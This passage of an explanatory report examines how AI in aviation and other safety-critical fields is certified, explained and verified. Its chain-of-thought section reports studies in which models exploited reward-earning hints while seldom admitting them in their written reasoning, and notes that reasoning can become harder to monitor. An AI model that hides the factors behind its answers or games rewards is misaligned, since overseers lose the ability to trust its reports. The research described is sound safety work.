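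The Act therefore allows online learning, while EASA's Issue 02 does not yet cover it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in road traffic management or electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

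Articles 13 to 15 will not apply directly to aircraft on either date. Article 108 requires EU rule-makers to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules. Aircraft manufacturers will meet these duties through aviation law, once EASA and the European Commission have finished the new rules.

### The FAA's route and the cruise-level adviser

The FAA works from individual applications and expects broader guidance to follow. When existing methods do not cover some aspect of a design, the agency and the applicant use an issue paper to set out what evidence will show that the product meets the rules. The FAA wants to start with low-risk uses and with "learned" AI, its term for frozen models.

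Collins Aerospace used this route for its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests altitudes to pilots. An airliner's most efficient altitude changes during a flight, partly because the plane gets lighter as it burns fuel. A conventional algorithm can calculate a good altitude but needs a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network.

The company chose this function because a mistake would do little harm. "We started small," a Collins speaker said in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*. Because the function was level D, Collins and the FAA could work out what evidence a neural network needs without exposing flights to much risk.

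Collins began with a white paper for the FAA that described the network's design and operational design domain, the data and training procedure, and the test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper that applies to several of its Technical Standard Orders, which are minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. The FAA did not relax its requirements for the network on the grounds that it was only one component of a larger piece of software.

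The FAA has thus approved the method by which Collins can show compliance. This approval does not extend to equipment that contains the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that the project shows that machine learning can be certified under existing processes. An agreed method provides a route to certification, but a product still has to complete it.

The low assurance level also made the agreement easier to reach. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) had already argued that developers could certify machine learning at level D under existing standards, without new regulations. Level D does not require structural coverage, so it is not a problem at that level that the measure fails on neural networks.

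The Collins speaker told Autonomy Global that engineers verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice". That describes level D fairly well, but from level C upwards engineers must also measure structural coverage, so the implementation does matter. We can therefore learn little from the cruise-level adviser about how the FAA could approve a learned component whose failure might kill someone.

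For learned models in general, the FAA expects developers to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed model meets them:

- how closely its output matches the expected output in the data
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- how large its errors are likely to be in use
- how much confidence each output deserves
- how much the output changes when an input changes slightly
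- whether the data cover all valid inputs

For a cruise-level adviser, the fifth characteristic might mean that a tiny change in the aircraft's weight should not move the recommended altitude by thousands of feet. The sixth might mean the data cover very heavy aircraft and unusually warm air as well as typical flights.

### A joint standard that is still unfinished

Manufacturers sell the same aircraft on both sides of the Atlantic and do not want to prove its safety twice by different methods. DO-178C solved this problem for ordinary software. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is now writing an equivalent for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft standard uses a W-shaped process similar to EASA's.

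The committee had scheduled publication for mid-2026, but *AI-based Tooling*, a June 2026 slide deck from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gives the end of the year as the new date. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A or B. The standard will be voluntary, and each regulator will decide whether to accept it.

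EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late to support its new rules. The FAA thinks the standard concentrates on how developers build a model and includes too little on evaluating the deployed one. A team can follow every step of the W-shaped process and still produce a poor model. Measuring the finished model's performance might reveal the problem. But those measurements are reliable only if the test data are representative, and a regulator needs records from the development process to judge whether they are.

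### Cars, medical devices and nuclear plants

Other industries face the same problem, but their documents differ in content and legal force. For road vehicles, three voluntary standards are prominent. ISO 21448 covers vehicles that are unsafe even though nothing has broken, for instance because a camera works poorly in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance specific to AI. UL 4600 calls for the developer of a self-driving vehicle to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use.

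The table's example for medical devices is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). US law requires the FDA's permission for many devices and for significant changes to them, but the agency's guidance on AI, including a draft from January 2025, is not binding. For nuclear power, the table lists binding US reactor rules, which apply to safety equipment and plant operation in general and were not written for AI. The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US also published non-binding joint principles in 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*.

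| Sector and source | Explanation | Robustness | Known limits | Change after approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road: ISO 21448 (voluntary) | No general duty to explain each output | Find the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour and search for unknown ones | Identify limits and foreseeable misuse, then restrict the function or warn the driver | Watch vehicles in use and reassess new risks |
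| Road: ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | Can support the safety argument | Set AI safety requirements and test against them with suitable data | Analyse where the AI's output may be inadequate | Monitor the AI in operation and renew the evidence when needed |
| Road: UL 4600 (voluntary) | A safety case that an independent assessor can follow | Argue that the vehicle copes with hazards, faults and unusual conditions | Define the operational design domain and plan for leaving it | Update the safety case and track safety indicators |
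| Medical devices: FDA (law and non-binding guidance) | Tell users what the output means and how to use it | Test on data that represent the intended patients | State known limitations in the labelling | Seek permission for significant changes, unless an authorised change plan covers them |
| Nuclear power: US reactor rules (binding) | No separate duty for AI | Safety systems must still work after any single failure | Operate within written limits and act when the plant exceeds them | Evaluate changes and seek approval for those that raise risk more than minimally |

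All three sectors require developers or operators to deal with known limits, but in different ways. A nuclear plant's limits are set in its operating licence, and its staff must act when a reading exceeds them. A medical device's limits may appear only in its labelling, which is little help if the doctor has not read it. UL 4600 calls for the vehicle itself to respond safely when it leaves its operational design domain, since there may be no driver to take over.

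ISO 21448 deals more directly than most safety standards with dangers that nobody has thought of yet. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and calls for developers to reduce the number that are both unknown and hazardous. A developer might drive test cars on new routes, find that wet road markings confuse the camera, and add that case to the tests. It is hard to know when to stop, because a month without new discoveries may mean either that few unknown dangers remain or that the cars have been driving in the wrong places.

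## Can people follow how the system reaches its decisions?

An air traffic controller with seconds to act needs a different explanation of what an automated system did than an accident investigator with months to study it. EASA's *Concept Paper* therefore separates operational explainability, for the people who use a system, from development explainability, for engineers, certification staff and investigators. Both differ somewhat from the legible models and traceable decisions that Bieger and Thórisson ask for.

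### One clearance, four demands

A clearance is an instruction to an aircraft, such as to change its height or heading. Carvell and colleagues illustrate safe practice with two imaginary flights, BAW123 and AEU666. BAW123 wants to climb to 35,000 feet, but AEU666 will cross its path at 33,000. A program clears BAW123 to only 32,000 feet, which keeps the two aircraft 1,000 feet apart even if nobody gives another instruction.

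| What people ask for | Who uses it | What it might be for this clearance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A legible model | Anyone reviewing the program before use | A rule: if two paths cross too closely, stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft |
| A traceable decision | Anyone reviewing this one clearance | A log: paths will pass 3 nautical miles apart in four minutes; 33,000 feet and above ruled out; 32,000 chosen |
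| Operational explainability | The controller, at once | "AEU666 crossing at 33,000", with that aircraft highlighted on the radar |
| Development explainability | Engineers, certification staff, investigators | Evidence of how the program handles all such crossings, and a recording of the data it received |

A system can meet one of these demands and fail the others. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that warns air traffic control officers (ATCOs) that paths will converge at 30,000 feet in five minutes, while its maker keeps the workings secret. The controller gets an explanation, but nobody outside the company can inspect the model. The weights of a published neural network are open to inspection, but hardly anyone can learn anything from them.

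More detail does not always make a decision easier to follow. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) comes from Project Bluebird, the British research programme that built Hawk and Falcon. It rejects showing an assessor every branch of an agent's decision tree in real time. One alternative it describes is a contrastive explanation: the agent turned aircraft A right because A would otherwise have come too close to aircraft B, and would have done nothing if B had been 1,000 feet higher. Engineers can test that explanation by moving B up 1,000 feet in the simulator and running the agent again; if the agent still turns A, the explanation was wrong.

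How much explanation a user needs depends on the system's authority. EASA asks for nothing beyond existing display rules at Level 1A, where the system only adds to what a person perceives. It asks for operational explanations starting at Level 1B, where the system helps to choose an action. Level 3B has no user to receive explanations, but engineers and investigators still need theirs. EASA wants recordings that let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, stored on an aircraft in memory that survives a crash. Such a recording could show that the program had the wrong altitude for AEU666. If the altitude was right and the clearance was still wrong, investigators would need to know more about the model.

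EASA also requires each explanation given to a user to be valid, but lists no method for showing that it is. This gap is serious because an explanation can be clear, brief and well timed but still false.

### Models simple enough to read

One way to avoid false explanations is to use a model that people can understand without a separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that a simple explanation could replace a complicated model if the two always agreed. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong in some cases, and users can't tell which.

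Rudin also disputes the assumption that simple models must be less accurate. Some US courts have used COMPAS, a commercial score whose formula is secret, to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Rudin describes a model with three rules, based on age, sex and number of previous offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS on data from Florida. A defendant can check those rules for errors, and can spot a mistyped number of offences much more easily than in a secret score.

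Rudin's argument works best when each input already means something, as age, weight and air temperature do. A team building a cruise-level adviser should therefore at least try a readable model first. The brightness of a single pixel means almost nothing, so people could read a list of rules about pixels and still not understand it. For images, she proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with examples from its training data. It might identify a bird by matching the bird's head to that of a known species. But a network still measures the resemblance, so people can see which patches it matched without seeing why it treated them as alike.

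Engineers can also limit how much of the system is opaque. A network could locate the edges of a runway, and a short readable program could decide whether the aircraft is lined up with them. People can check the program, but if the network locates the edges incorrectly, the program will still apply its rules to those incorrect positions.

Readable rules can also be wrong. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) says that rule-based agents such as Bluebird's are easy to interpret but generally assume a standard manoeuvre will be safe whenever the aircraft are in a familiar arrangement. A reader can confirm that the agent applies the manoeuvre correctly and still not notice that the wind makes it unsafe.

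Readable logic lets engineers find the part that needs changing. When instructors criticised Hawk for short-term plans that did not always take in the whole picture, its developers changed its logic to look for conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance. Carvell and colleagues credit these changes for Hawk's later pass in planning. Falcon had no second assessment, so nobody knows whether Hawk, the readable agent, was easier to repair.

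### Explanations fitted afterwards

When a readable model performs too poorly, developers often keep the opaque one and fit an explanation to its output. Feature attribution does this by dividing the output among the inputs. A common version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. This method switches the inputs one at a time from a neutral baseline to their real values, in every possible order, and credits each input with the average change in the output.

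A detector might output 1 for a conflict and 0 otherwise. A conflict requires two aircraft to be both less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. In the baseline, the aircraft are far apart in both directions. Switching only one distance to its real value leaves the output at 0, and switching the other as well raises it to 1. Each distance comes second in half of the possible orders, so each gets a credit of 0.5.

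The credits are correctly calculated and add up to the output. But a controller might conclude that changing one aircraft's height would remove only half of the problem, when it would remove all of it. A different detector that added half a point for closeness in each direction would get the same credits, and with that detector a change of height would halve the score. The attribution therefore can't show which of the two rules the model uses.

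Users can also find attributions impossible to act on. The European project ARTIMATION gave controllers charts of the factors behind predicted take-off delays, made with three attribution tools. Fennedy and colleagues report that the controllers preferred one tool but criticised all three because the charts did not show why the chosen factors mattered to their work.

For images, the usual output is a saliency map, which colours the pixels that supposedly mattered most. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested several kinds in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until it retained nothing it had learned. A map that reflects the network's computation should then change a lot. Some did, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed. That method tends to pick out edges in the picture whatever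 the network has learned, so an engineer could see a clearly outlined runway on the map of a network that cannot recognise runways.

Passing this test shows only that a saliency map depends on the model in some way. A stricter test is to erase the highlighted pixels and check whether the output changes, but an image with holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may react to the holes rather than to the loss of the runway. EASA lists saliency maps among the methods developers might use, and describes the list as illustrative while research continues.

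### Looking inside the network

Other researchers try to work out what a network's internal activity represents. They look for patterns that correspond to a concept, then alter those patterns and see whether the output changes as expected. This gives better evidence than a heat map, because the researchers intervene in the computation.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reaches its answers. They built a second model that imitates the first using parts that are easier to interpret, called features, and traced which features influenced which. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

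They also compared how the model did a calculation with how it described doing it. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to find its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. That description was plausible, but anyone who relied on it would have misunderstood how the model reached its answer.

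The method's coverage is still much too small for certification. The team says it gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. People took hours to understand the computation for a prompt of a few dozen words. An engineer could use such a method to discover that a runway detector relies on the runway lights and might fail when they are off. But to show that a network has no unintended behaviour, the engineer would have to account for the whole network or mathematically prove a limit on its outputs, which does not require understanding what its parts represent.

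### When a language model writes out its reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps might not be what led to the answer, even though they look like a trace of the decision. If a model advising a controller wrote that AEU666 blocked the climb, the controller could check that claim on the radar, but the model might have based its advice on something else.

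Researchers often plant hints to test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours another option, which they choose at random from those the model rejected. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer, because the hint very probably caused the switch, and check whether the model acknowledges the hint's influence in its written reasoning.

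Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models several kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers then trained models on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six kinds of task they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

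*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A controller's explanation of a clearance also leaves out many things and can still be true. The test can also err in the other direction, since a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. These are fair criticisms of the test as a measure of honesty, but they are less reassuring for safety, because the factor the model leaves out may be the one that makes its advice dangerous.

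Another approach is to alter the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer despite a mistake in a crucial step, the written steps probably did not determine that answer. The results varied with the model and the task, so a good score on exam questions is weak evidence about clearances. A later study found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, but it tested only one kind of hint.

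Faithfulness also differs from monitorability, which is how easily someone reading the reasoning can detect the behaviour they are looking for. *Lie to Me* cites work showing that models can look faithful and still be hard to monitor because they omit key factors, and that this varies sharply between model families. Monitorability can also fall from one version to the next, as OpenAI reported in September 2026 for its newest model. A developer who relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch errors would therefore have to retest that safeguard after every update.

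### How controllers judged two agents

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched two agents, Hawk and Falcon, handle simulated traffic and commented aloud on whether they could make sense of what they saw. One agent is rule-based and the other is an optimiser, so the two approaches can be compared on the same job. The researchers do not report how many controllers took part, and they call the findings preliminary.

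The display listed recent clearances and highlighted the "relevant" aircraft, meaning those that limited what the agent could safely do with a selected flight. For Hawk, an aircraft was relevant if it might come too close to the selected one. Falcon first looks for the most efficient route for a new arrival, finds the aircraft that affect it, then finds any others that affect those, and plans for the whole group together. The display therefore also showed Falcon's complete plans, which it could not do for Hawk because Hawk plans only its next clearance.

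The highlighting exposed at least one mistake and let the controllers see why Hawk was too cautious. Hawk marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it, but the controllers pointed out that the gap was closing at only 12 knots. At that speed, the faster aircraft would need 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles.

The controllers generally found Hawk easier to interpret, though not always. They could not understand why it kept giving headings to one aircraft that a competent controller would have allowed to resume its own navigation. Falcon's complete plans were useful, but one controller said there was "a lot to interpret". Procter and colleagues suggest that controllers can infer from Hawk's past clearances whether it behaves as though it had a plan. Doing so may help them predict Hawk, but could also mislead them, because it has no plan beyond the next clearance.

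The controllers did not trust an agent just because they could follow it. They often judged the agents' work to be below professional standards, and one described growing more negative each time an agent failed to act early on the same kind of problem. This is a good result for the display, because people who see a poor agent accurately should trust it less.

The agent that was easier to follow did not always perform better. Instructors found Falcon's techniques less recognisable than Hawk's, because Falcon tends to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. But Falcon passed coordination, which Hawk at first failed, partly because some aircraft did not reach the heights agreed with neighbouring sectors. Carvell and colleagues attribute Falcon's pass to its designers having made those agreed conditions a fixed constraint.

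### Do explanations improve decisions?

The controllers in the Bluebird study watched the agents without having to accept or reject anything under time pressure. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), by German researchers and companies, treats producing an explanation and making sure that people understand it as separate problems. Only experiments that measure decisions can show whether people who understand an explanation make better decisions as a result.

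Controllers don't always want an explanation. Fennedy and colleagues asked eight of them to imagine that an AI system had detected a conflict in a busy sector and proposed a solution, then varied the circumstances. All eight wanted an explanation when they had to write a report afterwards. Seven did not need one when they agreed with the advice. When they doubted the system, five did not think an explanation necessary, and one said that distrust would make them sceptical of any explanation. Several wanted to be able to call up an explanation when they had time, for example with a "Why?" button. The system was imaginary, but these preferences suggest that controllers most want explanations after the decision, when an explanation can no longer improve it.

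The European project MAHALO ran simulations with working controllers, 34 of them according to Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli. According to *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, the researchers first recorded how each controller solved conflicts and trained a model on the results. They then varied whether the advice followed the controller's own style, the group's average or an optimised solution, and whether the display showed a simple line, a diagram, or a diagram with text. Matching the advice to a controller's style affected both performance and acceptance, but Fennedy and colleagues report no main effect from the more transparent displays. This suggests that controllers judge advice largely by whether they would have done the same, though it doesn't prove that explanations are useless.

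ARTIMATION tested three conflict-resolution displays with 21 participants, 11 of them students. The first showed only the proposed solution, the second added a coloured map of good and bad options, and the third added a timeline and an alternative. Participants preferred the first, which gave no explanation. Fennedy and colleagues describe another experiment, in which explanations affected users' trust and brain activity, but there was no evidence that they made the advice easier to understand. This is close to the worst case for safety, in which an explanation changes how people feel about a system without helping them judge it.

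Medical researchers have tested this more clearly by deliberately giving people bad advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a standard AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if they also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding heat maps, which should have exposed the bias by highlighting irrelevant areas, reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but that difference could have been due to chance.

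People may not catch a model's errors even when they can read the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Only some of them could see the formula. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting its output. But people who could see the formula were worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The experiments did not involve controllers, who have even less attention to spare when they are busy.

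A developer therefore shouldn't count an explanation as protection against bad advice without testing it on bad advice. For the clearance at the start, the developer would feed the program a wrong altitude for AEU666 in a simulator and measure how often controllers reject the result, with and without the explanation. An explanation that just repeats the wrong altitude will make the clearance look more reasonable. An independent altitude reading beside it would give the controller a better chance of noticing the error.

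Safe operation does not always require an explanation in real time. EASA sees no need for one when a situation is too urgent, and expects users to rely instead on what they learned about the system in training. Controllers already do something similar, as they learn from experience which of their tools' warnings to ignore. It is harder for engineers and investigators to do without their kind of explanation, because they have to find out why a system failed before they can prevent it from failing again.

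## Does it keep working when conditions change?

A driverless car can have trouble with a smeared camera lens, a stopped school bus, a flooded street or a new type of scooter. Engineers call coping with any of these "robustness", but each requires something different of the car.

The smear is a small disturbance that leaves the picture almost the same as one the car handles well, so the car should behave almost the same way. Neural networks can fail even when the disturbance is small. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, mention attacks that fool a network by changing a single pixel.

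The school bus is a rare case inside the operational design domain. A car approved for city streets has to handle it even if the training data contain few examples. The flooded street may lie outside the domain, where nobody expects the car to drive normally. The car still has to detect the problem, which is a separate ability, and stop somewhere safe. The scooter is part of a slow drift. Traffic changes little from one day to the next, but after a few years the training data no longer represent the streets, and the developer has to decide how to update the model.

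People who call a system robust often mean only that it tolerates small disturbances, or only that it copes with unfamiliar conditions. The FAA asks how much a small disturbance in the input changes the output. Bieger and Thórisson are mainly concerned with unfamiliar conditions that arrive without warning. A network could satisfy the FAA on small disturbances and still be useless in unfamiliar conditions.

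Small disturbances are the easiest to test because they are the easiest to define. Rueß and Burton describe many automated systems as working in an "open context", an environment that nobody can specify completely. Any list of rare cases, however long, will omit one that eventually occurs on the street.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on an annual contest for programs that check networks mathematically, gives an example. One network in the contest was trained to recognise German traffic signs, and it identified 96.45% of German test images correctly. It identified only 81.50% of Chinese signs, an error rate about five times as high, even though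 its developers had removed every sign without a German counterpart.

A model can also fail after a shift because it learned an incidental cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no necessary connection with it. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the answer. If the developers set aside part of the same data for testing, the cue works there too, so the model passes.

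In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. About a third of the images from one system showed pneumonia, and about one in a hundred from the other. A network could identify which system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from details such as the markers that technicians place beside the patient. Knowing the hospital system therefore helped greatly in guessing the diagnosis.

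The researchers scored the pneumonia network on how well it ranked sick patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospital systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Ranking the images by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the first test.

More test images from the first two systems would not have exposed the problem. Developers need test data from a place that supplied no training data, and even then they learn about performance in only one new place.

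### Proving a property for every input in a region

Tests check one input at a time. Formal verification instead uses mathematics to show that a network behaves acceptably for every input in a region. For small disturbances, the region usually contains everything close to a known input *x*. If *f* is the network, *S* is the set of safe outputs and ε is the largest disturbance allowed, the property is:

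for every *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for each input number *i*, *f*(*x*′) is in *S*.

For a photograph, each input number is the brightness of one colour in one pixel. The property might be that the network still recognises a stop sign however those numbers change, as long as none changes by more than ε.

A toy network shows how a verifier can prove such a property. Suppose the input *x* is an aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline in metres, negative to the left and positive to the right. The output *y* is the size of a steering correction. The network has two neurons, and each applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0:

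*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*), *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

The engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5 when the aircraft is within 1 metre of the centreline. A bounding method passes the whole range from −1 to 1 through the network at once. It calculates that *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so *y* can't exceed 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method bounds *h*₁ and *h*₂ separately, even though they can't both be large for the same *x*.

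The verifier therefore splits the range at 0. If *x* is between 0 and 1, *h*₂ is 0, and if *x* is between −1 and 0, *h*₁ is 0. In both cases *y* is at most 1, which is below the limit of 1.5, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many distances in the range. If the limit had been 0.8, the verifier could have found a counterexample, such as *x* = 0.9.

Alternating between bounding and splitting in this way is called branch and bound. Another approach gives the network's equations to a solver, which treats each ReLU as having two cases, one where the number passes through and one where it becomes 0. A network with 300 such neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the solver can't try them all. It has to find neurons that can only be in one case throughout the region and rule out large groups of combinations at once.

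### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

Verification became prominent through ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers compressed its table of advice from more than 2 gigabytes into 45 neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the lowest-scoring one.

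In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them with a solver. One property says that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Some checks took seconds, some took days, and some never finished.

Ladner and colleagues now use the same networks for one of the easier contests. In 2026, three programs each settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of about two minutes per combination. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. An engineer would want to look at every counterexample, though some may be harmless, because the competition applies four of the properties to all 45 networks, including some they were not written for.

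The competition also includes larger networks. The table shows a selection, and "settled" means the best program either proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Network's task | Parameters | Property | Settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice obeys a stated rule throughout a region | 186 of 186 |
| Estimating the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | Estimate responds acceptably when sensor readings change | 62 of 62 |
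| Recognising indoor objects | 466,000–7.4 million | Answer stays right when the camera moves very slightly | 99 of 100 |
| Sorting small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Answer stays right when pixels change very slightly | 160 of 200 |
| Generating a road scene and judging the distance to a car | 500,000–68 million | Judged distance stays close to the distance requested | 20 of 21 |

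The competing team that proposed the test with 100 classes left out photographs that a simpler verification method could handle, so a verifier would succeed on ordinary photographs at a higher rate than 160 out of 200. The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs made up of 150,528 numbers. Difficulty also depends on how many numbers can vary. The road-scene networks are large, but only five numbers can vary, so the verifier has a much smaller region to search.

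Training a network to resist disturbances can make it easier to verify, but can also make it less accurate on undisturbed inputs. One group of networks in the competition sorts small photographs into ten classes. A network trained to tolerate changes of 2 steps on the 0-to-255 scale for each colour got 83.54% of undisturbed photographs right, and a verifier could guarantee 66.04%. A similar network trained to tolerate changes of 8 steps got 57.19% right, and a verifier could guarantee 35.49%.

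A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. The competition's overall winner gave one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, while the fourth-place program gave 94. Verifiers often assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers, which can change a result very close to the limit. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like verifiers to supply their proofs so that other people can check them.

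### Why a proof stops at the edge of its region

The ACAS Xu property about an aircraft directly ahead covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and a narrow range of angles and speeds. A successful proof covers every combination within those ranges, but not an aircraft at 1,900 feet, where the network might output any advisory. Engineers can write more properties to fill such gaps. Because the network has five inputs, each with a clear meaning, they may be able to cover the whole operational design domain.

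They can't do this for a camera. In the indoor test, the camera's movement is on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. A limit of 8 brightness steps excludes a cloud that darkens the whole scene by 20, though a driver would hardly notice the change. Each region also surrounds a picture whose correct answer somebody already knows. When a car in service takes a new picture, a verifier might prove that small disturbances won't change the network's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

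A more promising method lets engineers specify conditions in the world instead of changes to pixels, so its proofs are much closer to what a regulator wants to know. One set of tests joins an aircraft taxiing controller to a second network that generates its camera images. The inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine programs settled all 60 tests, and in 59 they proved that the controller stayed close to a simpler model.

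The guarantee still covers only images that the second network can generate. If that network was trained only on pictures taken in dry weather, it may be unable to generate standing water, in which case the proof will not cover a wet taxiway. Engineers then need evidence that the generated images represent the real ones, which raises the same problem of incomplete data.

### What broad pretraining changes

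Another approach is to train on so much varied data that fewer conditions are unfamiliar. The best-known evidence comes from CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) compared CLIP with a conventional network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Both recognised 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of object, accuracy fell to 60.2% for CLIP and 25.2% for the conventional network.

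That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that CLIP can handle unfamiliar kinds of images, because it was trained on images from the internet, which is full of sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training CLIP models on a large web collection restricted to natural photographs, then testing them on drawings and other artistic images. Much of CLIP's advantage depended on having seen such images during training. The paper concludes that training on web-scale data creates an illusion of generalising to new domains.

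This distinction matters for safety, but pretraining is still useful. A driving system trained on pictures of floods is better prepared for a flood than one that wasn't. But developers can't count on the same benefit for conditions that are rare on the internet, such as a particular airport seen through an infrared camera in fog. They also need to know what the training data contained to tell whether a system that did well on a test was handling conditions new to it.

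Pretraining doesn't reliably remove incidental cues either. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 pretrained models for microscope images of tissue, using data from 34 medical centres. Such images carry traces of the centre's staining methods and scanners, the same kind of cue the pneumonia network had relied on seven years earlier. None of the 20 models was fully robust to these technical differences, though some did much better than others. An earlier study of ten models by de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) found only one whose internal representation reflected the biology more strongly than the medical centre, and the difference was slight.

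These studies concern pictures and tissue, and none gives a failure rate for a vehicle. Driverless taxis provide better evidence of how automation performs in an open environment, because they already operate in conditions that nobody arranged.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Traffic lights went dark across the city. The taxis had encountered broken traffic lights before. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed.

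The unfamiliar part was how many traffic signals were dark at once. Waymo's cars drove through more than 7,000 of them that day, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up. Some cars waited at intersections with their hazard lights flashing.

If five workers each take 30 seconds to answer a car's request, together they can handle ten requests a minute. Normally, five requests arrive each minute and cars rarely wait long. If a blackout raises that to 15, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait ten minutes. A test with one car and one dark traffic signal would not reveal this delay.

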